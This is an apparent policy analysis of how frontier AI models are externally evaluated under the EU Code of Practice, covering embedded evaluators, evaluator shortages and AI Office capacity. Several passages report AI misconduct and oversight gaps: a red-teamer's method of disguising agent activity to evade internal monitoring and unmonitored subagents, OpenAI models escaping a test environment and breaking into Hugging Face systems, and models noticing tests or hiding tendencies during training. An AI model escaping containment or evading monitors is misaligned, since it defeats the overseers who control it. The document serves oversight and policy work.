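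*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that most outside testing still took place through an API. Some evaluators of 2026 models, including METR and SecureBio, reported testing versions with few or no refusals. This is roughly AL1 model access. Anyone judging an appointment should therefore not assume that a well-known evaluator had deep access. The evaluator's report should state which version it tested and for how many days.

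### Evaluators inside the company

API tests cannot show how a company uses its own models. Providers increasingly let AI agents write code and run experiments, and the danger depends on what those agents can access and who monitors them. Embedded evaluators, who usually work from the provider's offices, can examine both.

The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from another program, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. The employee also found a bug that left "subagents", helpers that an agent starts for itself, unmonitored. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a strong argument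 for giving evaluators inside access.

The second assessment shows that evaluators need more than a place to work on site. In July and August, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's internal models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned a two-day visit but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

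In a September post quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work and that the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

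METR's team at Anthropic has six members. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports the terms Anthropic announced. The evaluators have company laptops, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

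Gyges argues that the arrangement cannot work because METR has too few people and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. Six people cannot follow everything in a large company. His point about authority is also right, and it weakens Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners, whose authority comes from the law. But METR can publish that it lost access, which would embarrass Anthropic. Embedded evaluation is therefore a useful source of evidence, though a poor substitute for a regulator with its own powers to demand access.

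### How to design an embedded evaluation

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intended. Evaluators should have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company should give reasons whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company should name a senior employee who must respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body. Two of the paper's co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were vice-chairs of a working group for the Code, so they know its gaps well.

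A company that agrees to this takes on several risks. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, a court could order them to hand over their notes, and their findings may embarrass the company. Companies can reduce the risk to trade secrets with separate offices, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Banking supervisors already use similar rules. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room with read-only access to the systems of the bank they are inspecting. Companies can do less about embarrassing findings because, according to the paper, finding such problems is the purpose of the evaluation.

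Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine the training process as well. They would study versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards used, and how the company reacted to warning signs. Apollo calls this a training-run assessment and intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea. It argues that a model might learn during training to hide a bad tendency, so that tests of the finished model would miss it. Some evidence suggests that models change in relevant ways during training. When OpenAI trained its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent, according to a study cited by Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

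An embedded evaluation does not automatically satisfy Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which requires tests of the model for each systemic risk. Examining how a company monitors its agents is relevant to loss of control but provides almost no evidence about whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A provider that hosts an embedded team will usually need to bring in other evaluators or give that team further tests to run.

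### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 with different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The October review dealt with misalignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to argue that the risk is low, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of this report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have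 the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator with only the public report would probably have been too optimistic.

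The review could not settle whether the models were aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. A fuller report lets a reviewer judge the argument but not check whether the tests behind it worked, just as a reviewer with the complete field notes for the eagle survey could not check them without visiting the ridge.

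The November assessment went much further. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a judgment that a company is unlikely to volunteer.

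More access did not produce certainty, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the main result to the public, that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The public could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. That freedom is valuable, but outside readers still have to trust METR's judgment where they would normally check its reasoning.

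A provider could handle this better in a Model Report by giving the AI Office the evaluator's full report in confidence and publishing a redacted version. The evaluator should write both, so that the AI Office does not have to rely on the provider's summary of the findings.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Access to people matters as much as access to models. An engineer may mention over lunch that a monitoring tool has been broken since spring, which no document would have revealed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect staff to tell on-site evaluators things they would not put in writing, perhaps including concerns they have not raised with management. Staff will only speak this openly if they know they will not lose their jobs for it.

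On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

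Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Whichever is right, an OpenAI engineer who reads about the dismissals and does not know exactly what the policies allow will probably say less to the next evaluator.

The Code gives staff only limited help here, because its example about retaliation covers reports to the competent authorities, and METR is not one. The agreement between provider and evaluator should fill the gap by stating that the provider will not punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith, even if an answer turns out to include confidential information. The evaluator would have to keep that information secret, as it has already promised to do. Anthropic encourages its staff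 to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which is a good default. The agreement should also list the few subjects that are off limits and name someone who can decide doubtful cases within a day.

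## What a provider does when qualified evaluators are scarce

A provider can fail to find a qualified evaluator even if it offers generous access. Appendix 3.5 of the Code exempts a provider from external evaluation if it searched early for an evaluator but failed to appoint one, or if its new model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. Both exceptions apply to each systemic risk separately, so a model may need external evaluation for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

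### The two exceptions

To use the safer-model exception, a provider compares its new model with a "safe reference model". Samwald and colleagues let a model serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or if it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that a provider knows any model it built itself well enough. The new model has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Its scores on lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards can make it materially riskier.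 A cheaper, weaker version of an assessed model will often pass, but a new flagship usually won't, at least for the risks that grow with its abilities. The provider has to justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The failed-search exception applies when a provider could not appoint an adequately qualified independent evaluator "despite using early search efforts". The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must also promptly notify the evaluators it has identified, presumably so that they can plan. Because the call is only an example, writing directly to every plausible candidate might be enough, but a provider with only private emails as evidence would find it harder to prove that it had searched properly.

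### What follows from a failed search

A provider that finds no qualified evaluator may still release its model. Before doing so, it must consider the uncertainty of having no external evaluation when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.4, point 2, also requires it to justify in the Model Report how it met the conditions of the exception.

Taking the uncertainty into account should change the numbers. Suppose a provider won't release a model that can break into more than 20 percent of its practice networks, and its own team measures 13 percent. If an outside evaluator had found about the same, the provider might add 4 percentage points for skills that both teams failed to bring out, for a total of 17 percent. Without that evaluator, nobody has checked whether the internal team missed something, so 8 points might be more reasonable. That brings the total to 21 percent, and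 the provider has to add safeguards and reassess before it can release the model. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so a provider could add half a point, write that it had considered the uncertainty, and go ahead.

The justification should let the AI Office distinguish a real shortage from a half-hearted search. In a good one, the provider would give the dates of the call and where it was published, list the organisations it contacted directly, and state the fee, dates, access and publication rights it offered them. For each candidate it turned down, the provider would name the condition the candidate failed and state whether it had tried to solve the problem. A call could stay open for 20 business days without attracting any good candidates if it opened in late July and the provider offered three days with the ordinary version of the model and kept a veto over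 the report. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has been sending providers formal requests for information since August, so a provider should expect questions about its search.

A careful provider will write a justification for every risk that no independent external evaluator tested, although Measure 7.4, read literally, requires one only if "no independent external evaluator was involved" in the model evaluations. Under that reading, a provider that appointed an evaluator for cyber offence but none for CBRN would not have to explain why. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk and the Code's recitals favour readings that serve its purpose of assessing and reducing risks.

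The provider may submit the justification up to three weeks after release, just as it may with the explanation for choosing an evaluator. The AI Office could already know from the interim report that no outside test took place, because the provider must state there whether external evaluators influenced the decision to release.

After release, the provider still needs to find independent evaluators, because Measure 3.5 requires it to give them free access to the model and makes no exception for a failed search. If the model is among its most capable, the provider must also update the Model Report at least every six months, and a search that failed six months earlier is a weak explanation for still having no evaluators. However, the six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and uses have stayed the same, so one failed search could cover the model for as long as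 it is on the market.

The EIA Directive has no such exception. A developer that cannot find a competent ornithologist may not have someone else write the bird chapter. It has to wait, perhaps until the next breeding season, and that can delay a wind farm by a year. This comparison is a little unfair to the Code, because the competent expert corresponds to the provider's internal team, and the Code does not excuse a provider from having a qualified one. Still, a shortage of external evaluators need not delay a model at all.

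### Does a strict standard make the exception easier to use?

The exception creates an awkward incentive, because adding conditions for evaluators disqualifies more candidates and makes it easier for a provider to report that it found nobody. If only three organisations met the AI Office's planned standard, a provider could write to all of them in a month when they were busy, be turned down, and release its model without an external evaluation.

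One reply is that a lax standard makes the evaluation worthless and possibly harmful. The security firm in the cyber offence example had never tested a model and might have mistaken a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. A provider that relied on the firm's report would narrow the safety margin, whereas a provider with no report would have to consider widening it.

The objection is right about experience in evaluating models, and the reply is right about information security. Nobody can acquire that experience within a few weeks, so relaxing the condition would only let in poor evaluators. But a provider can supply a locked room and a clean laptop, so it should not reject a candidate for poor information security unless it has offered to host the work and found that this would not solve the problem. The AI Office could insist on this when it reads the provider's justification,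 and could also ask why the provider did not combine two candidates with different strengths.

The scoring system that the European Commission is developing would help the AI Office check a provider's search for evaluators, however strict its standard is. If the AI Office knew which evaluators met its standard for biology, it could ask them whether the provider had contacted them and on what terms. A strict standard is also less of a problem if the exception is burdensome to use. For example, a provider that had to double its safety margin whenever it had no outside test would search harder for a qualified evaluator.

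### Twelve weeks from call to report

The Code's two example periods, 20 business days of searching and 20 of testing, add up to eight weeks. They don't include time for choosing the evaluator, negotiating the contract or writing up the results, so the table adds modest guesses for these steps.

| Weeks | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Public call | Code's example |
| 5 | Comparing candidates, checking independence and security | Guess |
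| 6 and 7 | Contract, background checks, working logins | Guess |
| 8 to 11 | Testing | Code's example |
| 12 | Evaluator writes its report, provider responds | Guess |

Many providers release models faster than this. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading companies. If a company releasing at that pace waited until each model was ready before looking for an evaluator, it would release its next model before the evaluator had finished with the first.

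A provider therefore has to search for evaluators before it has a model to test. The Code does not tie the public call to a particular model, so a provider could run one call a year for each risk, check the candidates then, and agree contracts that leave only the dates open. The evaluator could design its tests while the model is still in training, try them on an early version, and repeat the important ones on the final version. Only the testing itself would then remain just before release. Some releases will also qualify as similarly safe or safer and need no external test.

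This also makes it easier to judge whether a search was "early". A provider that releases a flagship model every spring knows in autumn that it will need a biologist, so if it publishes its call in February, it has caused part of the shortage.

### How many evaluators there are

No register lists the organisations that could do this work, and the available counts don't show how many there are. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended the AI Office's workshop in December 2024, which led to the Network of Evaluators. But the Commission's call for participants required members only to have attended that workshop or another in April 2025 and to agree to join, so somebody who writes about evaluation but has never run one could be a member.

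The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, but they are not entirely separate from one another. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. A provider that wanted two independent opinions on the same model would need to check for such links between its evaluators, as well as for links between them and itself.

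A more useful estimate starts from organisations that AI companies have named as evaluators or that are known to do similar work. The table assumes that each organisation could provide one full-time team for tests under the Code.

| Systemic risk | Organisations | Teams | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | SecureBio | 1 | Covers biology, not nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Redwood Research, Transluce | 5 | Most are already working with OpenAI or Anthropic |
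| Cyber offence | Accenture, Booz Allen | 2 | Other business with AI companies may count against them |
| Harmful manipulation | None | 0 | No company has announced an evaluator for it |

This is a rough estimate and probably too low, since universities and smaller firms also test models and providers do not announce every contract. The assumption of one team per organisation is also a guess. METR has put six people into Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI, so it may have nobody left for a third provider, while Accenture could presumably assemble several teams. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, but that does not show that it has tested a frontier model for cyber offence.

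Estimates of how evaluators are distributed across risks are more reliable than estimates of their total number. Relatively many organisations study whether models deceive people or escape control, because concern about those risks drew many people into the field. Almost nobody has specialised in testing whether a model can manipulate a large population.

### How many evaluators the Code would need

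Ten providers that each carried out two full assessments a year, for four risks and with 20 business days per risk, would need 1,600 team-days of testing:

10 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 1,600

A team that works 220 days a year could do about 220 of them, so doing them all would take a little over seven full-time teams, or fewer than 40 people at five per team. The table above lists eight teams, which looks like enough.

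Teams cannot swap risks, so there can be enough teams in total but too few for a particular risk. Each risk requires 400 team-days, or nearly two teams. On these figures, loss of control has three teams to spare, CBRN is one short and harmful manipulation has none. An expert in deceptive models cannot fill in for a virologist, and because CBRN covers four subjects, a virologist cannot fill in for a nuclear physicist either. The same problem arises with languages if an evaluator has to test manipulation in Latvian or Maltese.

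Releases that coincide make the shortage worse. A team can do 11 assessments of 20 days in a year, so two teams could in theory handle the 20 that each risk requires. But if those 20 fell at random into eleven 20-day periods, some periods would have none and others four or more. On average, four or five assessments a year would come up when both teams were busy. Getting that below one would take four teams per risk, or 16 in all, more than twice as many as the total workload alone would require. Real releases may cluster even more, since companies respond to each other's launches.

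The assumption of two assessments a year may also be too low. If each provider released a model every two months and every release needed a full assessment, the work would take 4,800 team-days a year, or about 22 teams. A company that released four models in seven weeks would need about nine outside teams to test each model fully for all four risks.

Deeper evaluations would take more time per model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls the assessors good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Keeping that promise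 would take more of the same four organisations' time. A six-person team at each of ten providers would require 60 people, not counting those needed to test models for biological weapons.

### Why there are so few

Part of the reason is that an evaluator with enough staff for the busiest month has to pay them in the quiet ones too. A consultancy can move idle staff to other clients, but METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, so someone else has to cover that cost.

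Short grants do not help much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that all of them ran on time-limited resources. One, the language benchmark IrokoBench, depended on five separate short-term sources of computing credits. No project had all three of dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. These projects mostly tested languages and medical uses, not systemic risks, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluators of frontier models. But if a frontier model evaluator's funding ended with each project, its staff would leave and the next provider would have to start again.

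Independent evaluators find it hard to keep staff because AI companies want the same skills and can offer shares as well as a salary. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. Some people move the other way, and Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. Such a move adds to the supply of evaluators, but the person may have to wait a while before evaluating Anthropic's models.

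Security clearance limits the supply of CBRN evaluators in particular, because much of what a nuclear evaluator needs to know is secret. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods, meaning tests that use harmless substitutes for secret information. But only someone who knows the secret information can judge whether a substitute is good. Most people who know it work for governments or their contractors, and one country's clearance does not give access to another's files.

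Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the pool further, and each rule removes different evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum would exclude organisations that have other significant business with the provider, which mainly affects consultancies, while a rule about personal ties would mainly affect non-profits. SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards for accountants. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

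AI companies correctly answer that the field has always been small and close-knit, but this is also the source of the problem. If the AI Office applied all these rules strictly, it could disqualify most of the evaluators in the table above, and providers could then use the exception almost whenever they wanted. The rules on money and control should stay strict because they concern what the provider can do to the evaluator. Friendships and ties to former colleagues could often be handled by disclosing them and giving the work to another member of the team.

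### Why EIA consultants are easier to find

The market for EIA consultants is much older. European law has required environmental assessments since 1985, so a consultancy that trains an ecologist can expect to have work for them. Universities also teach ecology and acoustics for many other jobs, and acousticians can work on concert halls when there are no wind farms to assess. In 2013 the Finnish government told the Council that formally competent experts already wrote almost all assessments.

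The rules for environmental experts also exclude fewer people, because the experts do not have to be independent of the developer and most need no security clearance. Their knowledge lasts longer too. For example, what an ornithologist learned about eagles ten years ago is still useful.

Environmental experts can be scarce in much the same way as AI evaluators. Wind farm developers all want bird surveys in the same few months, and few people specialise in rare bats. But developers lose money when they have to wait, so they have a reason to book early and pay well, and consultancies have a reason to train more specialists. The Code's failed-search exception removes some of that pressure, because a provider that can release a model without an external evaluator has less reason to pay for training new ones.

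It would be better to make the exception temporary than to drop it, so that a provider had to commission the missing test within, say, six months of release. Dropping the exception might not help, because signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that faced months of delay because nobody could test for manipulation might refuse to sign, or might appoint the first candidate that met the conditions on paper.

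### Public institutes

Government institutes could fill some of the gaps. They do not depend on providers for money, and some can access secret information about weapons. The Code's definition of "independent external" does not exclude them. They may be the only realistic choice for nuclear and chemical risks.

These institutes differ a good deal in what they can do. The international network of such institutes has ten members, and Adan and colleagues traced what each did in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Eight ran models themselves at least once. The published reports record no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the leading institutes ran them. Those tasks are one of the closest things to manipulation testing in the published record. In the second exercise,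 Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform. An institute that has only written tasks or marked answers may be unable to carry out an evaluation alone, even if its name is on the report.

The exercises also show the value of local knowledge. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India had no member institute to check the Telugu and Hindi results. A provider that hired an English-speaking team to test for manipulation across the EU could easily make a similar mistake.

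However, a provider cannot order a public institute to test its model on a particular date. Governments set the institutes' priorities, and a change of minister can end a programme. Another drawback, which Kalkar and colleagues mention, is that salary caps make it harder for government bodies to compete with AI companies for staff.

Using the AI Office as the external evaluator would raise another problem. The Commission has had the power to run its own evaluations since 2 August 2026, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, as Martino Lena notes. Such tests could provide valuable evidence, but the AI Office also examines the provider's Model Report, so if it had done the external test, it would be judging its own work. It would do better to keep its tests for enforcement and let national institutes act as external evaluators.

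### Help for smaller companies

Under Appendix 3.5, small and medium-sized enterprises and slightly larger "small mid-caps" may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" but is not obliged to. A start-up could reasonably ask for an introduction to suitable evaluators, a template contract or money towards the fee.

This help matters to small companies because an evaluator with one free month will probably prefer a famous client. But few companies this small train models with systemic risk, and the help does not create new evaluators. If the AI Office helped a start-up hire the only available biology team, another provider would go without. Publishing a list of evaluators, with the risks each one can assess and the months when each is free, would help providers of every size and cost little.

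### Independent verification organisations

Several American states are trying to increase the supply of qualified evaluators through licensing. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws so far. California now lets organisations apply for official designation but does not require any company to use them, and Connecticut's pilot allows at most five organisations. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

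For European providers, these laws may worsen the shortage before they ease it. The Illinois audits will need many of the same people as the Code, and licensing people does not train them to evaluate models. But a guaranteed yearly audit gives evaluators a reason to hire and train, much as the EIA Directive did for ecologists. The Code's guarantee is weaker because it allows exceptions.

Kalkar and colleagues would make companies contribute to a common fund, with separate grants for training and new entrants. The fund's administrator would assign evaluators according to their capacity. This could help when releases coincide, because an administrator who sees every company's plans can spread out the work, whereas providers searching separately will all contact the same few people. Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to examine AI in schools and workplaces, as well as frontier models. There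 are good reasons for this, but it would make the shortage of evaluators worse at first. Many of the necessary bodies also do not exist yet, including any that could certify evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations form a consortium when no single one has all the expertise, with one of them accountable for the result. This part of the proposal needs no new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same, along with subcontracting. A provider could form a consortium now for CBRN by having SecureBio lead the work and bring in a chemist and a nuclear specialist from elsewhere. Everybody involved would have to meet the security rules.

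Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies in the United States and China review each other's models. These companies have the skills, and a rival could even meet the Code's definition of independence, which covers only dependence on the provider itself. But the provider would be giving a competitor the helpful-only version of its model, and the competitor would gain from a damaging report. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to work because the companies compete so fiercely.

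Providers could instead share the cost of evaluators. The Code's recitals encourage them to share test methods and infrastructure, which would save each new evaluator from having to build its own. Four providers could also jointly reserve a team that tests for harmful manipulation for a year, at a fixed fee and with agreed dates for each provider. The team would be certain enough of its income to hire people, and no provider would supply more than a quarter of that income.

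## Examining the report: the expertise of the authority

If nobody outside the provider has tested a model, the AI Office may be the first outsider able to question the provider's results. A competent authority is always in that position, because the EIA Directive does not provide for a second assessor.

### How an authority gets its expertise

Article 5(3)(b) lets an authority rely on outside expertise, and small authorities usually have to. A county that handles one wind farm every five years cannot easily keep a bat specialist on its staff. It could borrow one from a neighbouring county, ask the national nature agency, or pay a consultant. The consultant should have no ties to the developer, because Article 9a requires the authority to work objectively.

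Each of these options has a drawback. The neighbouring authority's ecologist may have two days free when the report needs ten. The nature agency knows about wildlife but not noise, and it answers when its workload allows. A consultant is quicker, but somebody at the county has to choose one, so the county must again judge expertise it doesn't have.

Access to specialists also does not help an official who does not know when to consult them. Bats hibernate, so a survey in December reveals very little about where they feed in summer. An official who does not know this will see no problem with the survey and will not consult a specialist. An authority therefore needs at least one generalist who has read enough EIA reports to recognise which chapters need a specialist.

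The European Commission's 2017 guidance on preparing EIA reports includes a checklist that can help this generalist. For each question, the reviewer notes whether it is relevant to the project, whether the report deals with it adequately, and what is still missing. Such a checklist works well for finding omissions but less well for finding errors. A reviewer could mark the survey methods as adequate because the chapter has a page about them, even though the surveyor did the fieldwork in the wrong month.

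The courts may not make up for an authority's lack of expertise. In the Slane Bypass case, the Irish High Court rejected the challenge despite its doubts about the planning commission. Authorities shouldn't rely too much on this ruling, since an objector with a bat ecologist's list of what the officials missed would have a much stronger case. A simple precaution is to record who examined each chapter, that person's field and what they asked the developer.

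### Asking the developer for more

When an authority finds a gap, its request under Article 5(3)(c) is limited to the kinds of information in Annex IV, but these include the methods and evidence behind the report's forecasts, any gaps in knowledge and the main uncertainties. The authority can therefore ask how the consultants arrived at "low bat activity".

The authority should gather the questions from all its reviewers and send them together. The European Commission explains in its collection of rulings that, since the 2014 amendment, Member States have had to ensure that final decisions come within a "reasonable period of time". A developer who receives four letters in four months will say that this period is over. But the authority also has to publish the main arguments for its decision, and interested parties can challenge the decision in court, so skipping a necessary question to save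 a month could cause a much longer delay later.

### The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent expert body with a role set out in Dutch law, has reviewed environmental impact reports since 1987. It advises the authority on whether a report contains the information needed for the decision and publishes that advice, but the authority still takes the decision.

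The Commission forms a new working group for each case, with specialists suited to the project. The group for an offshore wind farm might include an ornithologist, a marine biologist and an expert on underwater noise. A small authority therefore doesn't have to find these specialists or judge their skill. The specialists also see reports from all over the country, so they can tell when a chapter on bats is less detailed than usual.

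Since a new planning law took effect in 2024, the Commission's review has been compulsory for reports on plans but voluntary for those on individual projects. This is a weakness, because an authority with little expertise may be the least likely to notice that it needs the review. It would be safer to make review compulsory for projects with effects outside the authority's own fields, although somebody would still have to identify those projects.

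### How many people the AI Office has

In July 2025, the chairs of the Code supported giving the AI Office a safety staff of 100. A year later, its AI safety team had 38 people, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Another 34 of the office's 145 staff worked on regulation and compliance.

Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36 people for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave a figure of over 40 in a parliamentary reply. The counts may come from different months, but all are less than half of what the chairs wanted.

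The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the expected increase at about 40, shared between the safety and compliance units. Even if all of them joined the safety team, it would have fewer than 80 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

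Whether 38 is too few depends on what they have to do. Suppose that ten providers each submit two Model Reports a year, as in the earlier estimate of the demand for evaluators. If each of the 38 works 220 days a year, the team has 8,360 working days, or about 418 per report. That is ample for reading. But if the team also wanted to run its own tests for all four specified risks, with five people spending 20 days on each, it would need 8,000 days:

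20 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 8,000

That would leave almost no time for reading the reports, let alone for hiring, meetings and legal work. The AI Office can therefore examine every report closely but test only a few models itself. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems right, although the Office may sometimes have more reason to test a weaker model from a careless provider than a stronger one from a careful provider.

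The staff's skills matter as much as their number. According to Virkkunen's reply, most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They are well suited to assessing cyber offence risks, but a network specialist can't judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work.

Pay makes such gaps harder to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. At the time, the AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

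### Help from outside

Like a small county, the AI Office can use other people's expertise. The cybersecurity agency ENISA supports the department the AI Office belongs to. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the testers do not need its maker's cooperation.

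The Commission also invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, with a separate lot for CBRN risks. But contractors cannot help much without access to the models. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At that time, the Commission could only request access because its enforcement powers had not yet begun.

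The AI Act's scientific panel is the closest equivalent to the Dutch Commission. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in a personal capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office and can issue a "qualified alert" when it sees a systemic risk in a model, which gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate that model.

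The panel is still new. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members first met in person on 23 November. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and several kinds of risk, including CBRN. For now, the AI Office can consult individual biologists or chemists on the panel, if there are any, but should not expect a settled method for judging CBRN tests.

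### Rules for the Commission's own experts

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92(2) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the implementing act on evaluations and proceedings, sets out the detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August. Members of the scientific panel can start soonest because the Commission may appoint them without a call for applications.

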